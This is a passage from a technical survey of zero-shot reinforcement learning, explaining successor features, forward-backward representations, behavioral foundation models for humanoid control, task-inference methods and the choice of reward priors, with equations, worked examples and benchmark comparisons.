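The trouble is that a network which gives every state the same features predicts the next features perfectly. A standard remedy, comparing the predictions with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, prevented total collapse. But the features of different states still became more and more alike during training, so they could express fewer rewards. Jajoo and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

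$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert h_t - \bar\phi(s_t)\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\left\lVert\, \mathbb E\left[\phi(s)\phi(s)^{\top}\right] - I\,\right\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the slow copy and $I$ is the identity matrix. The new term pushes the features to be equally large and to overlap as little as possible. Even $\lambda = 0.01$ gave significantly better policies than omitting the term, and $\lambda = 1$ worked best. After training the features, the program freezes them and trains the successor features and the policy.

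Jajoo and colleagues compared RLDP with four other ways of getting features on simulated bodies. The table shows each method's average score over four tasks per body, out of 1,000. PSM (proto successor measures) learns features that predict the future visits of a fixed set of policies.

| Features | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Point mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 137 | 317 | 601 | 501 |
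| HILP | 348 | 194 | 290 | 308 |
| FB | 595 | 586 | 569 | 427 |
| PSM | 689 | 626 | 619 | 514 |
| RLDP | 621 | 610 | 613 | 671 |

RLDP scores about as well as much more complicated methods. The comparison slightly favours RLDP, because Jajoo and colleagues chose its number of features for each body by its score on these same tasks, but took the other methods' settings from earlier work. HILP's low scores are harder to explain. Park and colleagues had found it the best of nine methods, including FB, on a benchmark with three of the same bodies. They averaged its scores over four datasets per body, each recorded by a different exploration algorithm. Jajoo and colleagues used data from only one of those algorithms, which may account for part of the difference. The ranking of features seems to depend a good deal on the data and on who tunes the methods.

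RLDP's clearest gains came on narrow datasets, recorded by a partly trained policy alone or together with an expert. It had the highest average score over ten training runs on five of the six. For example, on a walker with data from a half-trained policy, it scored 84, against 56 for HILP and PSM and 44 for FB. RLDP learns its features only from recorded steps, while the other methods learn theirs by estimating long-run outcomes, which requires estimating the results of actions missing from the data.

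Good features don't guarantee good successor features. When Jajoo and colleagues kept RLDP's features but trained the successor features with the plain squared error of the recursion, the quadruped's average fell from 613 to 270. Di Ventura and colleagues note that when features are learned separately, their successor features may be hard to estimate. They point to TD-JEPA, a 2026 method that trains both together.

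### Which features are best?

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derives the best features instead of comparing candidates. He considers three kinds of random reward: independent noise at every state and action, a single random goal, and a random number of rewards in random places. The same features are optimal for all three. They are the reward functions for which the choice of action matters most, meaning those with the largest advantage for their size. The advantage is how much better an action is than the reference policy's average action in the same state.

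When outcomes are deterministic and $\gamma$ is close to 1, these are the eigenfunctions of

$$\Delta^{-1} + (\Delta^{-1})^{*}$$

with the largest eigenvalues. They describe how the reward varies over long distances. With $\gamma = 0$ the opposite holds, and the best features describe how the reward differs between actions in the same state. The three doors are a problem of this kind. Two features would be enough there, because adding the same amount to every door's payoff doesn't change which door to open.

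The Laplacian eigenfunctions also describe slow variation, but they are generally different functions, because inverting $\Delta$ and then symmetrising gives a different result from symmetrising and then inverting. The two sets of functions agree if the reference policy's movements look the same forwards and backwards in time. That never happens for a body with momentum, which can't reverse its velocity in one action.

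The theorem assumes a finite world and a strong penalty, of strength $T$, for departing from the reference policy. The result is exact up to an error of order $1/T^2$. It therefore applies to policies that are a small improvement on the reference policy, and Ollivier says it is unclear how far it extends in practice. Getting from a reference policy that explores at random to one that runs takes a much larger improvement.

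He also shows that a natural test of features doesn't work. The test is to draw random rewards, estimate their values from the features, and measure how badly the estimates violate the recursion that true values satisfy. For the noise and single-goal rewards, the average squared violation is the number of state–action pairs minus the number of features. A grid with 104 cells and 4 actions has 416 pairs, so any 50 independent features score 366, whether they are useful or not.

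Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features. He finds that Laplacian eigenfunctions and FB representations come closest to them among the methods tested in an earlier comparison, where those two also performed best.

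## Forward-backward representations and behavioral foundation models

With successor features, the designer chooses the features before training, and the agent can then handle only the rewards that those features express. A forward-backward representation (FB) learns features and policies together from a single objective. It predicts which states each policy will visit, and combining those predicted visits with a reward function gives the policy's value.

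### From future visits to values

The successor measure of a policy $\pi$ gives the expected discounted number of future visits to each state $s^+$, if the agent starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s^+) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1}=s^+ \mid s,a,\pi).$$

With finitely many states, the successor measure is a table, the successor representation that Dayan described. In a continuous state space, the chance of reaching any exact state is usually zero, so the successor measure assigns visits to regions of states. The discounted visits to all states add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

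If the reward depends on the state that the agent reaches, the value of an action is a weighted sum over states:

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s^+} M^{\pi}(s,a,s^+)\, r(s^+).$$

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, use a small example in which an agent starts in a hall and can wait or enter one of two rooms that it can't leave. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that enters the left room, entering now gives $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ discounted visits to that room. Waiting for one step and then following the policy gives 1 visit to the hall and 9 to the room. If the reward is 0.5 in the hall and 1 in the left room, entering now is worth 10 and waiting first is worth 9.5. If the hall's reward rises to 2, waiting first is worth 11, which the agent can calculate from the same visit counts without taking a step.

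Under the new reward, though, the best plan is to wait forever, which has a value of 20. We can't learn this from the table above, because it describes a policy that enters the room. Finding the best policy for an arbitrary reward requires the successor measures of many policies, and storing a table for each is infeasible.

### Two networks and a task vector

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, compress all these tables into two networks. The forward network $F$ takes a state, an action and a task vector $z$. The backward network $B$ takes a state. Each outputs $d$ numbers, and $z$ also has $d$ numbers. Training makes their product approximate the successor measure:

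$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s^+)\,\rho(s^+),$$

where $\rho(s^+)$ is the share of the training data in state $s^+$. One can think of $F$ as a summary of where the agent will go and of $B$ as a summary of the ways to reach a state. (Touati and Ollivier let $B$ take an action too, for rewards that depend on actions.)

Each $z$ also has a policy, which chooses the action with the highest score:

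$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top}z.$$

When someone supplies a new reward function, one average produces the task vector:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[\,r(s)\,B(s)\,\right].$$

Substituting the factorisation into the weighted sum for the value gives $Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^{\top}z_r$ for every $z$. When $z = z_r$, the value of each action under $\pi_{z_r}$ is $F(s,a,z_r)^{\top}z_r$, which is the score that this policy maximises. The policy therefore takes the best action according to its own values, so it is optimal by a standard result in dynamic programming.

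For the task of reaching a state $g$, the recipe reduces to $z = B(g)$, because the scale of the reward doesn't matter. Adding two such vectors gives the task of reaching either state, and subtracting one gives the agent a state to avoid. Touati and Ollivier tested both kinds of task in mazes and in the video game Ms. Pacman, and the agents took sensible routes. The values for "either goal" are not the sum of the values for each goal, so the method needs $F$ to take $z$ as an input.

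### Training without rewards

The training data are transitions $(s,a,s')$ with no rewards attached. The networks minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s^+) - \gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)^{\top}\bar B(s^+)\right)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\right].$$

Here $a' = \pi_z(s')$, the state $s^+$ is sampled from the data independently of the transition, $z$ is sampled at random, and bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks.

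The loss comes from a recursion in which the expected visits to $s^+$ from $s$ equal the probability that the next state is $s^+$, plus $\gamma$ times the expected visits to $s^+$ from the next state. The squared term covers the second part by training the prediction from $s$ to be $\gamma$ times the prediction from $s'$ for a randomly drawn $s^+$. Two networks that always output zero would make this term zero. The last term prevents that solution by raising the predicted visits from $s$ to $s'$, the state in which the recorded transition ended.

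Expanding the square turns the landing probability into that last term. The term is an average over recorded transitions, so training does not require computing the landing probability or $\rho$. Every transition ends in some state, so each one provides a training signal.

The program also keeps the average of $B(s)B(s)^{\top}$ close to the identity matrix, since doubling $F$ and halving $B$ would leave their product unchanged. With continuous actions, it trains a separate policy network to maximise $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$.

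FB is closely related to successor features. As *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, $F(s,a,z)$ contains the successor features of $\pi_z$ for the features

$$\phi(s) = \left(\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^{\top}]\right)^{-1}B(s).$$

Each $z$ therefore stands for a reward function, $\phi(s)^{\top}z$. Drawing a random $z$ at every update randomizes the reward, but the policy receives $z$ as an input, so the mean-reward theorem doesn't apply. The transitions also stay valid for every $z$, as in relabelling.

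### What a finite rank throws away

If the factorisation were exact for every $z$, the recipe would give an optimal policy for every bounded reward function. Touati and Ollivier prove this, and they prove that an exact factorisation exists in a finite world if $d$ is large enough. When the average error in $F^{\top}B$ is at most $\varepsilon$ for every starting point, the policy for $r$ loses at most

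$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\max|r|}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 3, against a best possible return of 100. This is a demanding level of accuracy, because the quantity that $F^{\top}B$ approximates averages 100 in this case, and 0.01 is one part in ten thousand of that.

Zheng and colleagues largely answer no to the question in their title. They prove that an exact representation requires $d$ to be at least the number of state–action pairs, so no finite $d$ is enough in a continuous world. With a smaller $d$, some reward functions produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values. For example, a reward that is uncorrelated with $B$ gives $z = 0$, so multiplying it by a huge number increases the error without changing the predicted values.

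The three-door example shows how a missing dimension can lead the policy to a worse choice. With three dimensions, $z$ can list the payoff behind each door, and the policy opens the best one. If $d = 2$ and $B$ can express only the average payoff and the difference between the middle door and the outer two, rewards A and B get the same $z$, because they differ only in how they treat left and right. The predicted payoffs are then 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 for both, and the policy opens the middle door, as an uninformed policy would, even though the designer specified the reward completely. The policy would have been optimal if the two dimensions had instead described the difference between left and right and the difference between middle and outer.

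It therefore matters which dimensions FB keeps during training. A low-rank approximation of the successor measure mainly keeps the slow, long-distance patterns of movement, so FB tends to reproduce broad differences in reward and blur local ones. In a four-room maze, Touati and Ollivier's agents with $d = 25$ often stopped right next to the goal. The predicted values were visibly sharper with $d = 75$.

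A modest $d$ can still serve a large family of tasks. In a ring of $n$ states where the agent can step either way, two features, a sine and a cosine of the position, are enough to reach any state. In Ms. Pacman, with 148 possible goal positions and input from the screen, FB's success rate rose with $d$, and the best version matched a method trained specifically to reach goals. Giving $B$ only the character's position helped, because the model could then express any reward that depends on position without having to predict the rest of the screen.

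### How FB compared in 2022

The original experiments were mostly about reaching goals. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, ran the first broad comparison of FB with successor features, using ten ways of obtaining the features. They tested the methods on 13 tasks: running, walking, standing, flipping and jumping with three simulated bodies, and reaching 20 goals in a maze. The training data came from three exploration algorithms that collected transitions without pursuing any task. They trained each combination ten times.

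At test time, each method received 10,000 states labelled with the new reward or, in the maze, the goal itself. The reference score came from TD3, trained once per task on the same recorded data with that task's rewards. This score shows roughly how well a policy can do with those data, so comparing against it avoids penalising a method for gaps in the recordings.

FB reached 81% of TD3's score on average across tasks and datasets, and 85% on the data from the best-suited exploration algorithm. Laplacian eigenfunctions came second with 74%, and no other features did consistently well. In the maze, even the agent's exact coordinates failed as successor features, because a reward for being at a particular point can't be written as a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$. All the environments were deterministic and fairly small.

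Later comparisons have been less flattering to FB, as the scores for RLDP and PSM showed, and FB's own scores vary between implementations.

### Motion recordings as a restraint

*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) defines a behavioral foundation model (BFM) as an agent that can produce approximately optimal policies for any reward specified at test time, without further learning. FB is one way to train such a model, but this is much harder for a humanoid body, which falls over under almost any random policy. Exploration therefore produces mostly recordings of falls, and most possible reward functions would reward movements that nobody wants.

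Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, steer FB with recordings of human movement. Their method, FB-CPR, produced a model named Meta Motivo. The recordings contain body positions but no actions, rewards or labels. FB-CPR adds three things to ordinary FB training:

1. It converts each recorded motion into a task vector by averaging $B(s)$ over the motion's states, as if every state in the recording earned the same reward.
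2. It trains a discriminator, a network that receives a state and a task vector $z$ and estimates the probability $D(s,z)$ that the state came from a recording with that $z$ and not from the policy $\pi_z$.
3. It trains a second value network, $Q$, on the reward $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, which is high when the policy's states resemble the recording.

The policy then maximises

$$F(s,a,z)^{\top}z + \alpha\,Q(s,a,z),$$

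so $\alpha$ sets how strongly the recordings restrain it. The discriminator receives $z$, which ties each policy to its own motion and not merely to human movement in general. When the researchers removed that input, the model followed motions less well, though it did about as well on rewards. Dropping the FB term $F^{\top}z$ hurt both.

The simulated body has a 358-dimensional state and a 69-dimensional action. Training used 8,902 motions, totaling about 29 hours, and 30 million steps of the agent's own experience. Tirinzoni and colleagues then tested the agent on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 held-out motions. Each specialist in the table trained on a single reward, pose or motion. ASE is an earlier method that also learns a family of policies from motion recordings.

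| | Average return on 45 rewards | Poses reached | New motions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 250 | 98% | 94% |
| FB-CPR | 152 | 48% | 83% |
| FB-CPR, 288 million parameters | 180 | 66% | 84% |
| ASE | 106 | 22% | 40% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the smaller model reaches 73.4% of the specialists' performance, averaged over seven measures. Four of those measures concern following motions, where the recordings help most. On rewards alone, the smaller model reaches 61% and the larger model 72%.

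Part of the remaining gap comes from the reward functions. Fifty people compared video clips of FB-CPR and TD3, the specialist for rewards. They judged that both solved the reward tasks about equally often, but rated FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't penalize flailing arms, so TD3 had no incentive to avoid them.

The model is also fast to use. A planner with access to the true simulator scored 178.5, about 18% more than the smaller FB-CPR, but needed at least 30 minutes for a 300-step episode. FB-CPR took 12 seconds, including the time to compute the task vector.

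FB-CPR performs poorly on ground movements and on others that are rare or missing in the recordings. It receives information only about its own body, so it can't walk around an obstacle or pick anything up. The body and its physics were also fixed, a limitation that the later BFM-Zero addresses.

### Choosing the right task vector

A pretrained model may contain a good policy for a new reward, but averaging $r(s)B(s)$ over labelled states may not find it. This averaging is equivalent to fitting the reward by least squares on the features $\phi$, which weights every labelled state equally. Most recorded states usually matter little for the task, so the fit is less accurate on the states that matter most.

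For example, suppose 90% of the recorded states are in a hall, 9% in a kitchen and 1% in a pantry, and the new reward is 0 in the hall, 0.5 in the kitchen and 1 in the pantry. The model has a single feature, which is 0 in the hall, 1 in the kitchen and −0.5 in the pantry, so $z$ is one number. Fitting the reward by least squares gives $z \approx 0.43$. The predicted reward is then 0.43 in the kitchen and −0.22 in the pantry, so the agent settles in the kitchen and earns 0.5 per step. With $z = -1$, the agent would settle in the pantry and earn 1 per step, although the average squared error would be about 13 times as large.

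Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, make the general point with a bound. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the fitted one, with optimal policies $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\hat r}$. Then the return lost by following $\pi_{\hat r}$ is at most

$$\lVert M^{\pi_{\hat r}} - M^{\pi_r}\rVert_1 \cdot \lVert \hat r - r\rVert_\infty.$$

The loss is zero if the fit is exact. It is also zero if the two policies visit the same states, however wrong the fitted rewards are. Least squares optimises only the fit. Nobody knows in advance which states the optimal policy visits, so Tu and colleagues rely on the rule of thumb that it will mostly visit states with high rewards, and that two reward functions ranking states in the same order tend to produce similar behaviour. They state that this is an empirical observation with no guarantee.

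Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares vector $\hat z$ and divides the labelled states into a high-reward set $G$ and the rest, $N$. It then improves $z$ by gradient descent on

$$\log\sum_{s\in G}e^{-\phi(s)^{\top}z} + \log\sum_{s\in N}e^{\phi(s)^{\top}z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\left(\phi(s)^{\top}z - \phi(s)^{\top}\hat z\right)^2\right].$$

The exponentials make the sums depend mostly on the worst mistakes, which are the high-reward states with the lowest predictions and the low-reward states with the highest. The last term keeps the predictions near the least-squares fit. In the example, the pantry is $G$, and both logarithms fall as $z$ falls, so with a small enough $\lambda$ the method moves $z$ below zero and sends the agent to the pantry. The method doesn't change the networks, and 500 steps take about a second on a single graphics card.

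Tu and colleagues tested BLS on OGBench, a benchmark of mazes and robot-arm tasks where the agent gets a reward only for success. The table shows average success rates over nine task groups for models with different features. ICVF is another method for learning features without rewards.

| Features | Least squares, body sensors | BLS, body sensors | Least squares, images | BLS, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
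| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| FB | 40.8% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% | 35.7% | 39.8% |

BLS raised every average, but in one large maze it lowered FB's success from 51.5% to 45.7%. The gains were smaller but widespread on denser rewards, where most states give some reward. When applied to FB-CPR, BLS improved performance on 42 of the 45 humanoid rewards. Small values of $\lambda$ work best for rare rewards and large values for dense ones, so a user needs some idea of which kind applies.

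Their most striking result came from raising $d$ from 50 to 500 in one maze, using HILP features and a fixed number of labelled states. The success rate fell from 74.3% to 9.2% with least squares, but only from 87.7% to 79.6% with BLS. Increasing $d$ is the obvious way to reduce the blurring of values, but it also means estimating more numbers from the same labels, and least squares performed much worse in this test.

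There is another way to correct for rare states. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, point out that a trained FB model already contains an estimate of how much more often $\pi_z$ visits a state than the data do:

$$w_z(s) \approx (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}\left[F(s_0,a_0,z)\right]^{\top}B(s).$$

Their method, ZOL, searches for the $z$ with the highest average reward under these weights, with penalties for straying far from the data. A pantry that takes up 1% of the recordings then counts in proportion to the time the candidate policy would spend there. Across 16 locomotion and maze tasks, ZOL raised FB's average score from 592.5 to 627.2. In Tu and colleagues' tests on OGBench it did no better than least squares (40.2% against 40.8%), so the benefit seems to depend on the task. ZOL is also affected by any error in $F$ and $B$, because it calculates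 the weights from them.

### When the reward can only be found by acting

All of this assumes that someone can label thousands of recorded states with rewards. If the agent observes rewards only while acting, it has to infer $z$ from experience, as in meta-RL. A pretrained model makes this far easier, because only $d$ numbers are unknown and each observed reward is roughly a weighted sum of known features.

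*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* builds OpTI-BFM on this structure. After $t$ steps, the agent's estimate of the task vector and its record of what it has seen are

$$\hat z_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_i \phi(s_i)\,r_i, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^{\top}.$$

If each feature marked one region of the world, $V_t$ would simply count the visits to each region. At every step, the agent picks the task vector that maximises

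$$\psi(s_t,z)^{\top}\hat z_{t-1} + \beta_t\sqrt{\psi(s_t,z)^{\top}V_{t-1}^{-1}\,\psi(s_t,z)},$$

where $\psi$ is the model's successor-feature network ($F$, in the case of FB). The first term is the return that the agent expects from $\pi_z$. The square root is large when that policy would pass through states whose features the agent has rarely observed. The agent therefore favours policies that might be excellent, and it stops favouring them once the rewards show otherwise. In practice, it scores 128 random candidates and takes the best.

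For a version that changes $z$ only between episodes, the total loss over $n$ episodes grows roughly like $d\sqrt{n}$, so the loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features and policies, a reward that is linear in the features, and an exact search for the best $z$.

The experiments used an FB model on twelve tasks with a simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped. Within five episodes, or about 5,000 steps, OpTI-BFM matched the same model with a task vector computed from 50,000 labelled states. It learned faster when $z$ changed at every step than when it changed once per episode, although the guarantee covers only the once-per-episode version. The method can also follow a reward that drifts. When the walker's target speed gradually rose or fell, an agent that weighted all its observations equally struggled to keep up, while one that gradually discounted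 old observations did better. Discounting them too fast left the agent too uncertain to settle on good behaviour.

*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) arrives at nearly the same formula by treating task inference as a bandit problem in which every task vector is an arm. At each step, an algorithm picks a task vector, the pretrained policy turns it into an action, and the environment returns a state and a reward. This suits a pretrained model because the agent only has to explore what the model can use. If the features describe position but not speed, for example, the agent has no need to try different speeds.

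Bagot and colleagues tested this in a 9 × 9 grid with nine features. Without rewards, the agent covered the range of its features at least as fast as a path through every cell would, but it skipped some corners because entering a region was enough to switch on that region's feature. With noisy rewards, the agent found the best behaviour after 100 to 150 steps, somewhat more than the 81 labels needed to label every cell in advance. The test was easy in one important respect, since every reward was an exact weighted sum of the features. They say that the method can't proceed if the features don't encode the reward, and they also tuned by hand how quickly exploration tapered off.

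### Coverage, convergence and specialists

No choice of $z$ can make up for experience missing from the training data. Touati and colleagues accept that FB won't cover tasks that differ too much from the recorded behaviour. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) lists lack of data among the causes of a poor factorisation, and uses the model's uncertainty to decide where to explore next. But a large and varied dataset isn't sufficient. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an FB model offline on all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had collected, using advantage weighting to correct for overestimated actions. The offline model performed substantially worse than FB-CPR. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't discover by acting that its value estimates are wrong.

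Zheng and colleagues raise a different objection. FB's policies depend on $F$, and $F$ has to predict where those policies go, so the training target moves whenever the networks change. They prove that the usual argument for convergence fails here, which leaves open whether FB converges. In their three-state world, after 100,000 training steps, FB's error in the successor measure levelled off at about 0.04, and its policies still differed slightly from the optimal ones. These errors are small in absolute terms, but a three-state problem should be easy to solve accurately.

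Their remedy, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of only the fixed policy that collected the data. $F$ then no longer needs $z$, and the error in the three-state world falls below one in a million. At test time the agent improves on that policy once, by choosing the best first action on the assumption that the old policy takes over afterwards. This can be enough in the hall with two rooms, but may not be in a task where every step has to be better than the recordings.

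On ten groups of benchmark tasks, one-step FB scored 1.4 times as high as FB on average. Most of the absolute gain came from the quadruped (645 against 246) and the cheetah (378 against 271). One-step FB scored slightly lower than FB on the walker (379 against 400). Part of the quadruped gap probably comes from the implementation, since FB scored 569 on the quadruped in Jajoo and colleagues' tests, though that is still below one-step FB's 645.

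A specialist trained on a single known reward still does better on that reward than any of these models, because they are trained to handle rewards that nobody has specified yet. A user with one task and plenty of computing time is therefore better off training a specialist, but 45 tasks would require 45 specialists. As a compromise, Touati and Ollivier suggest starting from the model's estimate $F(s,a,z_r)^{\top}z_r$ and learning a correction from real rewards.

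Such corrections need enough data. Tu and colleagues tested two methods that adjust a pretrained model's behaviour using 20 episodes of labelled experience per task. Averaged over five kinds of features on OGBench, the two methods succeeded 27.7% and 20.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% for plain least squares and 35.1% for BLS, which took no extra steps in the environment.

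## Which reward functions to train on, and how many one policy can cover

Training a policy on task vectors requires choosing which ones to use. Universal successor features and FB usually draw them at random, hindsight experience replay uses goals, and RCRL multiplies the coefficients of a known reward by random factors. Each task vector stands for a reward function, so each of these choices is a reward prior (a distribution over reward functions), even if it isn't described as one.

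Given a prior $\beta$, zero-shot training aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\left[J_r\left(\pi_{z(r)}\right)\right],$$

where $z(r)$ is the task vector that the system computes for the reward function $r$. The ideal prior would be the distribution of tasks that users will later ask for. Nobody knows that distribution during training, so the designer has to guess.

### Ways to draw a reward function

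Ollivier describes several priors for a designer who knows nothing about future tasks. These priors require only recorded experience, in which $\rho(s)$ is the share of records in state $s$.

The white-noise prior gives every state its own independent reward:

$$\beta(r) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)^2\right]\right).$$

The reward in state $s$ is then normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $1/\rho(s)$. Neighbouring states have unrelated rewards, and rarely recorded states tend to have rewards further from 0.

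A temporally smooth prior makes large changes in reward between consecutive states unlikely:

$$\beta(r) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\rho}\left[(r(s)-r(s'))^2\right] - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)^2\right]\right).$$

The second term, with a small $\alpha > 0$, is needed because the first is zero for any constant reward, however large. Suppose an agent has wandered at random through the 21-cell corridor for a long time. One reward function gives 1 in the left half and −1 in the right half, and another alternates between 1 and −1 from cell to cell. The white-noise prior makes the two equally likely, but the smooth prior makes the first about six times as likely.

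For sparse rewards, the designer can draw a goal state $g$ from the data and set the reward to $1/\rho(g)$ at $g$ and 0 elsewhere. This scaling makes the reward average 1 over the data. Without it, every policy in a continuous state space would have zero value, because the chance of hitting an exact state is usually zero.

A prior with scattered goals draws $k$ goals and gives each a random weight $w_i$, which can be negative:

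$$r(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{w_i}{\rho(g_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[s=g_i].$$

If the weights follow a standard bell curve, this prior approaches white noise as $k$ grows.

Finally, the designer can use a neural network with random weights as the reward function. This also gives similar rewards to similar states, but here states are similar when the numbers that describe them are close. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall have nearly the same coordinates, so a small random network gives them nearly the same reward, even if walking from one to the other takes a hundred steps.

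### The prior behind successor features

A system based on successor features follows the optimal policy for the fitted reward $\phi(s)^{\top}z$, where $z$ is the vector of regression weights. Ollivier's result on partial descriptions implies that this is the best policy only if $\phi(s)^{\top}z$ is the mean of all rewards with the same $z$.

Ollivier proves that this holds under the white-noise prior. The part of the reward that the features miss is then independent of the part they capture and averages zero, so ignoring it is optimal. Successor features therefore rely on a white-noise prior, although they were not originally presented that way.

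Under other priors the procedure can fail badly. Suppose the only feature in the corridor is the agent's position, from −10 to 10, and the data cover all cells equally. A goal at cell 3 gives $z \approx 0.08$. The fitted reward is 0.08 times the position, so the agent runs to cell 10 and stays there. But if the designer knows that every task is a single goal, each goal gives a different $z$, so $z$ identifies the goal. The best policy for $z = 0.08$ is then to walk to cell 3.

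The same argument applies to FB, whose task vector is equivalent to regression weights. This is a reason to train the policies directly on the fitted rewards instead of through the forward network $F$, since the two approaches give the same policies only if $F$ is trained perfectly.

### When the best features are narrow

The designer can also train the features to maximise the expected return under a prior over reward functions. Ollivier shows that, for white noise and smooth priors, this amounts to alternating between training each policy $\pi_z$ on the reward $\phi(s)^{\top}z$ and increasing $\phi(s)^{\top}z$ in the states that $\pi_z$ visits. States where this reward is already high attract more visits, which raises it further, so the features can become very narrow.

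In the three-door example, suppose each door's payoff is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and the task vector is a single number, a weighted sum of the payoffs. The best such sum is the difference between two of the payoffs. The agent then opens the better of those two doors, always ignores the third, and earns 0.56 on average. It would earn 0.49 if the number instead compared the middle door's payoff with the average of the other two, and 0.85 if it knew all three payoffs.

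Similarly, if an agent can reach any state and stay there, and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the best single feature is nonzero at only two states. The agent goes to whichever of them has the higher reward. A smooth prior favours two states that are far apart, but the feature is still nonzero at only two.

These features are optimal for their prior, so if they look wrong, the prior is probably a poor match for the tasks people care about. A prior of random goals has the opposite effect, because the features have to locate a reward anywhere in the world and can't be zero almost everywhere. Ollivier therefore suggests mixing priors, which is easily done by alternating between them during training, but says it is unclear how much this helps.

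### Encoding a reward from examples

Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, tested a mixture of priors. Their method, FRE, replaces the regression with a learned encoder, so the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features. It trains the encoder as follows:

1. Draw a random reward function, pick 32 recorded states and compute the reward in each.
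2. Feed the 32 state–reward pairs, in no particular order, to a transformer, which outputs a bell curve over task vectors. Draw $z$ from it.
3. Give $z$ and 8 other states to a second network, the decoder, which predicts the rewards in those states.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the prediction error, with a small penalty on how much information $z$ carries.

The program then freezes the encoder and trains a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ on recorded data, drawing reward functions from the same prior. A user with a new task supplies 32 states labelled with rewards, and the encoder turns them into a task vector $z$.

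A third of the training rewards are for reaching random goals, a third are random linear functions of the state, and a third are small random neural networks. The prior over reward functions needs some structure, because completely random functions can't be compressed into a short vector.

Frans and colleagues compared FRE with FB and successor features on a simulated ant in a maze, on the walker and cheetah, and on a robot arm in a kitchen. FRE received 32 labelled states per task, and the other two methods received 5,120. Scores run from 0 to 100.

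| Method | Ant in a maze | Walker and cheetah | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRE | 52.8 | 51.5 | 66 |
| FB | 25.8 | 43.4 | 3 |
| Successor features | 11.8 | 40.9 | 1 |

FRE did much better in the maze and the kitchen, but FB was better at making the walker and cheetah move at a required speed, scoring 64 to FRE's 34 for the walker and 51 to 20 for the cheetah. The encoding may not explain the whole difference, because Frans and colleagues trained FRE's policy with an algorithm that avoids actions missing from the recordings, while FB and successor features used a different algorithm and different code.

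The 32 examples also need to be informative. For goal tasks, the program made sure they included the goal. If 1% of the recorded states count as reaching the goal, 32 random examples miss them all 72% of the time, and the examples then don't show where the goal is.

The most useful experiment for choosing a prior is one that trained separate agents on different parts of the mixture, with the same training budget, and tested them on four kinds of task in the ant maze.

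| Training rewards | Reach a goal | Move in a direction | Random reward landscape | Follow a path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| Goals | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear functions | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Random networks | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
| Goals and linear functions | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |

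An agent trained only on goals was the best at reaching goals but nearly useless at moving in a set direction. Training on a mix of reward types made it somewhat worse at reaching goals but almost doubled its average score. Frans and colleagues conclude that more diverse rewards make a more capable agent. Their results support this well for combining goals with linear functions, but adding random networks raised the average by only 0.4, far less than the variation between training runs. They describe their choice of prior over reward functions as somewhat ad hoc and don't know whether a single best prior exists.

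### Drawing tasks from recorded behaviour

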